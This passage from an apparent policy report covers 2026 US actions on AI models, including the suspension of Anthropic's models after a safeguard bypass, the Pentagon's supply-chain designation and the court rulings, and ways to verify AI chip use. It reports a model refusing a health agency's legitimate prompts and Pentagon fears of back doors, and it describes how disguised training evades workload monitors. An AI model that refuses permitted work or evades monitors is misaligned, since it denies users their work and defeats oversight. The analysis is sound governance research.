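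Both steps are doubtful. Fable's users never receive the model, and the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export in such cases. The Remote Access Security Act was still before Congress. Mayer Brown also points out that "technology", in export law, means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name one. The department had never before used a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The firm accepts, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

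Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick six days after the order. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence the department had and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. They also wanted to know whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering it to act, and who would decide when access could resume. A judge would have asked much the same questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government, but Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the suit ended after access returned. That left the legality of the order undecided.

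On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos came back before Fable, even though it has fewer safeguards, because its users were organisations that run and defend critical American infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable again the next day, 19 days after losing it.

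Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding requests more often than before.

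The order therefore achieved something, but it is much less clear that this required 19 days without the models. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, three days after the order. If they had met three days before the order, officials would at least have learned that Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. But the company might not have moved so fast without an order.

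### A request instead of an order

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in the same month without being ordered to. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June had set up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before releasing it. OpenAI showed officials what GPT-5.6 could do and, at their request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company called this a short-term step towards wider release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", as Sobhan reports.

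A staged release is much easier on customers than a recall. Nobody had built a business on GPT-5.6 yet, whereas companies using Fable had to search their software for anything that relied on it, as a law firm's note published by Mondaq advised. Officials had also seen GPT-5.6's abilities before they asked for limits.

But OpenAI had nothing to appeal, because a request gives a court no decision to review. An official making a request also doesn't have to cite a law or show evidence. OpenAI announced its limited release two weeks after the government had forced a rival to shut down its best models, so it is hard to say how free the company felt to refuse. A government can use such requests to get most of what it would get from a ban, without meeting the legal tests for one.

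### Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon dispute is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued. Most of what follows comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, later in special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

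That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause.

On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation would label the company a danger to national security, while using the Act would imply that it was essential.

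Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is about reliability. Emil Michael, the under secretary who set out its reasons in a memo, described Claude as a black box that might contain hidden biases or back doors. Even without a back door, a developer that dislikes a mission could train its next model to avoid that kind of work, and commanders might find out during an operation. According to Lawfare, government lawyers said undisclosed guardrails could endanger soldiers and civilians.

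Safeguards can interfere with a government's work unintentionally. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic fixed the problem promptly, and nothing in the court record suggests bad faith. But a ship under missile attack can't wait for a supplier to fix a refusal, as a health agency usually can.

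Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. The company may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander would need an executive's permission during a crisis, which the Pentagon understandably found unacceptable.

Another question is who has the right to set limits. Congress and the courts already restrict what the military may do, and voters can replace the politicians who oversee it, but not Anthropic's board. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the Pentagon must be able to demand more from an AI supplier on which its missions depend. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war into its contracts, officers would have to remember which lawful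 orders each piece of software would carry out.

Anthropic answered that the Pentagon could stop buying from it, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model the military has already deployed. The limits existed only in writing. To change anything, Anthropic would have to train and deliver a new model, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it.

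### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Challenges to the two designations went to different courts, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Key wording | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate", which the court read as "arrange, operate, or control" |
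| Decision | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had backed away from its claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. The government's only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, and that claim rested heavily on the company's public criticism.

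Lin didn't believe that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "I think we are very close here". Within weeks, the government was discussing how its agencies could use Mythos. Lin ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic also went beyond what the law allowed.

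The judges in Washington started from different wording. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble. But Anthropic acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more, and that future models would refuse work the Pentagon thought its contract allowed.

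Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority's worry about how Anthropic might design future models is more convincing than Michael's worry about remote interference, because testing cannot reveal every request that a model might refuse. But all the leading developers train their models to refuse some things, so the same worry applies to them. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's petition accuses the majority of turning a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The open dispute over Anthropic's contract did give the Pentagon a more specific reason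 to worry about Anthropic than about other developers. Still, it is odd to use the same label for a supplier that announces its limits in advance and one that hides sabotage in its product.

Since the rulings concern different laws, both can stand. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their Pentagon work, but the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

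### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft had faced a similar decision about a foreign military. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. The company continued to supply Israel with cybersecurity services.

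Microsoft could switch these services off because it hosted them, but Anthropic could not switch off a copy of Claude that the Pentagon had already deployed. A host's refusal is therefore a much stronger threat, and a military that depends on a host has more reason to worry about that company's opinions.

A company can have a good rule against mass surveillance and still be poorly placed to notice when a customer breaks it. Microsoft examined its own business records but did not read the customer's files, out of respect for the customer's privacy. It had supplied the unit for years and acted only after journalists published their findings.

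The case also complicates the argument that elected governments should decide. Israelis elect their government, but the Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank whose calls the unit recorded cannot vote in Israeli elections. When a state uses AI on people outside its electorate, its voters have little reason to protect them, and a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks available. These people also have no say in Microsoft's decisions, so they depend on the ethical judgment of its managers and on press coverage.

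### What elections and secrets can justify

Distinguishing a refusal to deal from a penalty resolves much of the Pentagon dispute. Lin noted that nobody disputes the Pentagon's freedom to choose its own AI supplier, and Amodei publicly accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Either side could have refused to deal with the other. They disagreed about whether the government could also penalize Anthropic by damaging its business with other customers.

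An election gives officials a good claim to decide how the armed forces fight and what they buy. It gives them a much weaker claim to punish a supplier that refuses, at least when others will agree. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of its break with Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal therefore did not give it a veto over the Pentagon's decisions.

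If only one company had a model good enough to run missile defence, its refusal would be close to a veto over national policy. The government would then have a strong case for compelling the company to supply the model, preferably under a law Congress wrote for that purpose. The case for leaving such decisions to companies therefore weakens as their refusals matter more. Anyone who wants developers to check governments has to accept that a developer powerful enough to do so effectively would itself be an unelected power.

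The government can also claim to know things that a developer doesn't. In June, officials might have had intelligence that a foreign service was already using the bypass, which they could hardly have published. That month, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If the comparison is even roughly right, few people would want a company to have the final say over who gets them.

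But judges can examine classified evidence in private, so the need for secrecy is only a reason to keep it from the public. When the Pentagon had to justify its designation in Lin's court, its entire rationale was Michael's memo. The Commerce Department's evidence wasn't necessarily as thin, but officials who cite national security will sometimes have little evidence, and outsiders can't tell when unless someone independent is allowed to examine it.

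### What developers know, and what they merely believe

In both disputes, Anthropic understood its own systems better than the government did. It knew it couldn't check nationality or intervene in a deployed model. Officials got both points wrong or overlooked them.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was largely technical. Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough. The Pentagon could test that claim, and a developer that has watched its model fail has something useful to contribute. But the objection to mass surveillance depends on whether the law gives Americans enough protection against AI surveillance. That is a political question, and knowing how to train a model doesn't make anyone an authority on it.

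A company doesn't need authority to refuse on grounds of conscience, though. Most people would let a printer turn down a pamphlet, even if the printer's politics were foolish. Anthropic's objection appears sincere, since the company refused after Hegseth had threatened the designation. It later presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But conscience only justifies a developer's refusal to take part, and gives it no right to decide what the military does with somebody else's model.

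### What a fair process would add

The best argument for acting first and explaining later is speed. Suppose officials learn of a bypass and think there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, and a day of tests would settle the matter. Shutting the model down at once has a 90% chance of needlessly depriving users of it for a day, while waiting has a 10% chance of exposing the public to a day of harm. By the threshold rule, officials should act at once if a day of harm would be more than nine times as bad as a day without the model, which could easily be true of a serious hacking tool.

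That justifies a one-day shutdown, but Lutnick's order ran "until further notice". After the first few days, the government had time to state its reasons and hear the company's answer. A law could allow emergency orders but make them lapse after a week or two unless officials gave reasons and a judge or an independent panel approved an extension. The right to sue is not enough alone, because an order can do most of its damage before a court rules. Legion sued eleven days into the shutdown, and the controls ended a week later.

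On the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports. It has since proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Officials could use similar scores to decide when to step in. Government testers would need to do the scoring, or at least check it, because a developer has an incentive to score its own problems as minor.

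The law already required the defense secretary to consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and notify Congress before excluding a supplier under § 3252. The government conceded in Lin's court that it had made procedural errors. In the Washington case, which involved the other law, the majority treated similar errors as harmless, reasoning that a hearing beforehand would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

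That may be true of Hegseth, who announced the decision as final before formally making it. But as a general principle, it gives the least protection to companies facing officials who have already made up their minds. It also undervalues what officials can learn from a hearing. The Pentagon concluded on its own that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, and it retreated from that claim only after the company produced evidence in court. If it had asked Anthropic first, it might still have dropped the company as a supplier, but it would have known that it was doing so over two disputed contract terms rather than a risk of sabotage.

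Companies that withhold services owe their customers some of the same things. A hospital or ministry that builds its work around a model needs to know in advance which uses the developer forbids, and to have a chance to respond before losing access. To its credit, Anthropic had put its two limits in writing from the start. Granting exceptions by telephone was a much worse idea than publishing rules, because customers can't plan around decisions that depend on who answers the call.

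## Checking how AI chips and computing power are used

A supplier that sets rules for its customers still has to find out whether they comply. So far, officials and companies have mostly inferred this from who owns a customer, where it is and how much it buys. Checks on actual use could replace some of that guesswork. In the earlier example, a supplier should refuse any customer more than about 2% likely to be hostile. A check that caught misuse early enough to prevent 90% of the harm would raise that limit to about 17%.

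Checking how chips and computing power are used works only if the supplier can act on what it finds. This is much easier for a cloud operator than for an exporter whose chip has ended up in the wrong country.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware by how close they are to practical use. These are the ones that bear most directly on checking:

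| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A visit, serial numbers, inventory lists | Which chips are on site that day | Deployable now |
| Chip registry | Records of production, sale and transfer | Who should have each chip, and where | Near-term |
| Delay-based location check | The timing of a chip's signed replies | The chip's greatest possible distance from a server | Near-term in software |
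| Cloud usage records | Bills, chip-hours, network and power data | How much compute each customer used | Deployable now |
| Workload classification | Power, memory and activity readings | Whether a chip is probably training a model | Deployable now if the operator cooperates, otherwise near-term |
| Attestation | A signed report from the chip | The chip's identity and the software it runs | Near-term for commercial use, research needed against a hostile owner |
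| On-chip metering | A count of operations | Total computation | Research needed |
| Time-limited licence | A regulator's signed permission | A chip that works only while the permission lasts | Research needed |
| Proof of training | Saved copies of a model and its data records | Whether the declared training produced the model | Research needed |

"Research needed" means the idea is plausible but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. If the companies started now, enough chips would be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

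### Counting and inspecting chips

A registry is easiest to start at the factory, because few factories make advanced chips. Registering chips that companies have already sold is much harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them, but the data centres it had identified held only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a government with intelligence agencies could find more. Small sites would still be hard to find, since they employ few people and look like ordinary buildings.

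Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, assess ten checks that they think the US could introduce within about a year. They rate each for maturity, effectiveness and intrusiveness, based on their own judgment rather than tests. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective. Inspectors compare the serial numbers on a random sample of machines with those on record, and they should also confirm that the machines work. In 2026, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had deceived inspectors with non-working replicas.

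Inspections are intrusive and take more staff time than BIS has. Video tours require fewer resources but are easier to stage, so Avellar and Grunewald rate them only moderately effective. They rate the effectiveness of paper trails as low.

Chip sellers can also inspect their customers' sites, though they may not want to find violations. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube del sudeste* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation by US and Singaporean authorities. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had examined all of Megaspeed's sites and counted every unit. In December 2025 Nvidia promised to visit the sites again, but in November 2026 it would not say whether it had.

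Instead of sending inspectors, BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to, for example, a nearby US embassy. If a buyer had moved 10% of a large stock of chips to a prohibited country and BIS asked for 20, the chance that none of the 20 had been moved would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the buyer would probably fail the check. If the buyer had moved only 1%, a request for 20 chips would catch it 18% of the time, and BIS would need to request about 230 for a 90% chance of catching it.

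Honest owners would find this a minor nuisance. Data centres already replace broken chips, about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056 that Avellar and Grunewald cite. But BIS would first need a registry to choose chips from, and embassy staff who could recognise a fake.

### Timing a chip's replies

A location check uses the fact that signals take time to travel. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long this took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second. If the round trip takes t seconds, the signal has covered the distance twice, so

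distance ≤ 200,000 × t / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. A cautious checker could instead assume the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 km a second, which nothing can exceed. The limit would then be 1,500 km.

Suppose that the server is in Kuala Lumpur. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 1,900 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply proves that the chip is close enough to rule out China on either figure. A 20-millisecond reply allows 2,000 km, so it does not rule out China. It also doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip, because a slow network could delay the reply even if the chip were in the next street.

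Servers therefore have to be close to the data centres they check. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that updating the chips' built-in software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The server cost matches the figures in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, which are 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. Ansari's estimate is lower, at several dozen servers and a total under $1 million over several years. Any of these amounts would be a small expense for Nvidia.

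Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips, and Nvidia has built a version of it into Fleet Intelligence, its software for managing data centres. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the location estimate would be about as accurate as those of other internet services, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. That should usually be enough to identify the country a chip is in.

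Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has been generally available since May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it works on three generations of chips but provides cryptographic proof of identity only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It was optional for customers at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that this made it a poor tool against smuggling, because an operator with something to hide could decline to use it.

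Nvidia has since changed its policy. In early November it required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol their chips if they wanted to become official partners. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of Epoch AI's worldwide total, which includes other companies' chips.

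It is still unclear how strong this check will be. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. Press accounts also differ on who does the checking. Infobae describes customers using the tool during BIS audits to prove where their chips are, while TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia will verify the location. If customers decide what to show and when, officials will learn much less than they would from a continuous feed.

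The method also works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network. It can't track chips through ports or warehouses, and smuggling typically happens in transit, according to the investigations that Transformer describes.

### Recognising a chip by its imperfections

The timing is of little use unless the reply comes from the right chip. Today the chip proves its identity with its secret key, which an owner with advanced laboratory equipment might be able to extract. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a chip by its physical quirks instead.

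Their program makes the many processing units on a chip race to read and increase a shared counter, and records the order in which they reach it. Tiny manufacturing differences make some chips' results differ from others'. The server sends a number called a seed that changes the pattern of the race, so it can request a new result each time. Before the chip is sold, someone would record its results for many seeds. The server would later send one of those seeds, compare the new result with the recorded ones and time the reply.

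Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on every chip, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the recorded fingerprints and tried to match the other two. They identified the correct chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match from a pair of runs (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

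This is a good result for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a very small test. An error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 mistakes each time 100,000 chips were checked. Even the perfect score is statistically compatible with an error rate of 1.5%. The test also asked which of 24 known chips had produced a result, which is easier than noticing that none of them had. Tee and Happel still need to find out whether the fingerprints survive shipping, temperature changes and years of use.

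The program is also slow. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, hundreds of times longer than the signal's journey. If the running time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the distance would be uncertain by about 2,900 km. The program would have to run much faster, or take almost exactly the same time on every run, before it could replace the key in a location check.

### What cloud records show

Location says nothing about who is using a chip, because a customer in Beijing can rent one in Malaysia. Cloud operators already keep records of their customers' use for billing. Avellar and Grunewald propose that operators use them to calculate the computation that each large customer has done, and report it twice a year:

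computation = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. If a customer rents 500 H100s for 60 days, the total at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier is about 1.03 × 10²⁴ operations. It would be about 7.7 × 10²³ at 30% utilisation and 1.3 × 10²⁴ at 50%.

That difference could decide whether the customer had broken a rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The customer's bill alone would not show whether it had exceeded that limit. The US remote-access rule avoids this problem by limiting the capacity that restricted customers can use, which an operator can count exactly.

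The records are ready to use, and an operator can keep them without reading anyone's data. But each operator sees only its own customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that operators share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Such a system would not cover a company that owns its chips.

They also suggest comparing a customer's declared purpose with its line of business. For example, a provider might question a small biology laboratory that rents an enormous amount of compute. They rate this check's effectiveness as low, since a plausible company can have bad intentions, but the check takes little effort and may reveal careless offenders.

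In their paper, no check on users or uses gets more than a medium rating for effectiveness. Only on-site inspections, return requests and location checks get a high rating, and all three establish where the chips are.

### Telling training from other work

Training and running a model put different loads on a chip. During training, the chip repeatedly runs the model on examples, works out how each weight contributed to the errors, and updates the weights. During inference, when the chip runs a finished model, it does only the first step. A checker can look for the difference without seeing the model or its data.

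*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests distinguishing training from inference by monitoring whether the weights in memory change, and estimates that this method would take up to three years to develop. It says the precision of the numbers a chip uses probably would not be a reliable sign, because developers also train with low precision.

When Ansari published the taxonomy in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against operators who disguised their work. Several researchers have done so since. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded, once a second, nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. Training accounted for 867 runs, almost half of them disguised,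 and the other 537 were inference or other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining.

Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time overall. To estimate its accuracy on unforeseen disguises, they removed each of 20 families of disguise from its training data in turn and tested it on that family. Accuracy averaged 95.2% across most of these families, and 92.2% when they included disguises designed with knowledge of earlier classifiers. On the hardest disguises, accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%. The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless work.

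These readings come from software on the machine, so the method suits a cloud operator checking its tenants. A government that didn't trust the operator would need chips that protected the readings from interference, or it could measure the power from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier identified the type of work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it.

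They then recorded 680 examples of training under four disguises. For three of the disguises, the classifier caught at least 99% of the examples, even when it had not seen that disguise before. For the fourth, it caught only 48% to 88%, but this rose to at least 98% after they added a test for the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even an operator who escaped detection would lose some of the benefit of cheating.

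In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the work that an operator had declared and looked for anything that didn't resemble it, rather than teaching a classifier to recognise forbidden work. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small model. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, which lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. It took a median of 3 seconds to detect them and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

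At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day. The rate is based on one alarm, which is too few to estimate it well. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would trigger alarms on many chips at once, but nobody has yet tested this on a real cluster. The method also needs a complete and honest recording of the declared work for comparison. If the recording is bad, the monitor can miss hidden training and give no warning. Inspectors can guard against some of these failures by running known training and checking whether the monitor detects it.

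A single power meter for a whole building would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of large training runs, in which thousands of chips compute and then exchange results about once a second. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Against the best disguise they found, it missed up to 73% of five-minute periods but still caught at least 87% of runs over a day. In small-scale trials, training with that disguise took at least nearly twice as much compute. However, all the power data was simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

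Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation took place, because the energy used per operation varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computation can be hidden.

### Building the checks into the chip

Attestation is the most advanced of the built-in methods. The manufacturer builds a key into a chip such as the H100, which the chip can use to sign a report of its identity and software. Attestation could eventually resolve a conflict between privacy and oversight. The confidential computing feature that hides a hospital's work from a cloud operator could also let the hospital prove one fact about that work, such as that it stayed below a compute limit, without revealing anything else.

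Attestation is still far from doing that for a large training run. Ansari wrote in April that Nvidia's version did not yet support work spread over several chips, but developers train leading models on thousands. Nvidia also designed it to protect cloud customers from one another, which is easier than protecting a chip from its owner.

On-chip metering would count operations directly, so nobody would have to guess utilisation. The H100 already has counters, but engineers built them for finding faults. One proposal would add up to 10,000 small security blocks to a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. These would take little space, since they would total up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The main obstacle is making the counter trustworthy when the chip's owner can tamper with it. Ansari doubts that blocks this small would leave enough room for protection.

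The same blocks could enforce a time-limited licence. The chip would start with an allowance of computation, and a regulator would have to send a signed renewal before the allowance ran out. Without a renewal, the chip stops working in one design and falls to 1% of its normal performance in another. Unlike the other methods, this would give a government some control over chips already exported.

Proof of training concerns the model instead of the chip. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records the data used in between. An inspector picks an interval, repeats the training from the saved copy at its start and checks whether the result matches the next one. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁴ operations, or about two months on the 500 H100s in the earlier example. The inspector would also need the weights and data, so one proposal is to do the work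 on a neutral computer that both sides trust. Even a perfect proof would show only how the developer trained the model it declared, so inspectors would still have to account for the developer's other chips to rule out a second, secret model.

Ansari argues that none of this hardware has to be unbreakable. A state with a good laboratory can probably defeat the protection on one chip, but doing so for thousands would be very expensive. It may be enough for tampering to leave marks that an inspector can find later, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use.

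### Kill switches and back doors

A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and a back door is a hidden way around its security. In 2025, as Congress considered the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on chips, China's top cybersecurity regulator called Nvidia in to ask whether its chips had back doors. Nvidia said its chips had neither back doors nor kill switches, and that adding either would be a bad idea.

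The objection to kill switches is strong. Whoever stole the regulator's keys might be able to shut down data centres around the world, including those that hospitals and banks depend on. Even without a theft, a buyer would have to trust a foreign government never to use the switch in an unrelated dispute. In June, an official order suddenly ended users' access to the Fable model, and a licence system would extend that risk to chips that customers had paid for. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, cannot turn off a country's reactors. Some designs would require several governments to agree before a chip lost its licence, but nobody has worked out the details.

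These arguments are much weaker against location checks. As Transformer reported, a delay-based check needs neither a kill switch nor a back door. It reveals a chip's approximate location and doesn't access the customer's data. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could add the feature without weakening its chips' security. Nvidia has published the code of the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on customers' machines, and the company says the software can't disable a chip or change what the chip does.

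China has some reason to be suspicious, though. Customers can read that program but not the proprietary design of the chip underneath it. A Chinese official who follows the research will also find detailed proposals for chips that stop working when a foreign regulator withholds a signature, and may reasonably see location checks as a step in that direction.

Nvidia also feared that foreign customers would stop trusting its products, and some critics of the bill warned that tracking would drive those customers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed tracking rules "burdensome" and asked for a technical review first. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds suggests that it now considers the commercial risk acceptable, or at least smaller than the risk of angering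 Congress. It is too early to know whether customers will leave.

### Why honest customers may refuse a check

A government or company may refuse an inspection even if it is complying with every rule. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that it endangers the state. Often no arrangement does both. They find this problem in the Cold War, the great-power rivalry before the Second World War, and the inspections of Iraq after the Gulf War.

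Inspecting data centres raises the same difficulty, because an inspector who counts the chips also learns where they are, how the building gets its power and how much spare capacity its owner has. All of this would help an enemy plan an attack, and some of it would help a competitor. Scher and colleagues think reliable checks on chip use would probably require inspectors to have continuing physical access at first, and they list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their proposal.

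*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look very closely to tell them apart. If the technology is also found throughout the armed forces and the economy, close inspection exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement. AI chips have both problems. An army and an online shop can use identical H200s, and an inspector might have to examine the work each does on them to tell which use is military.

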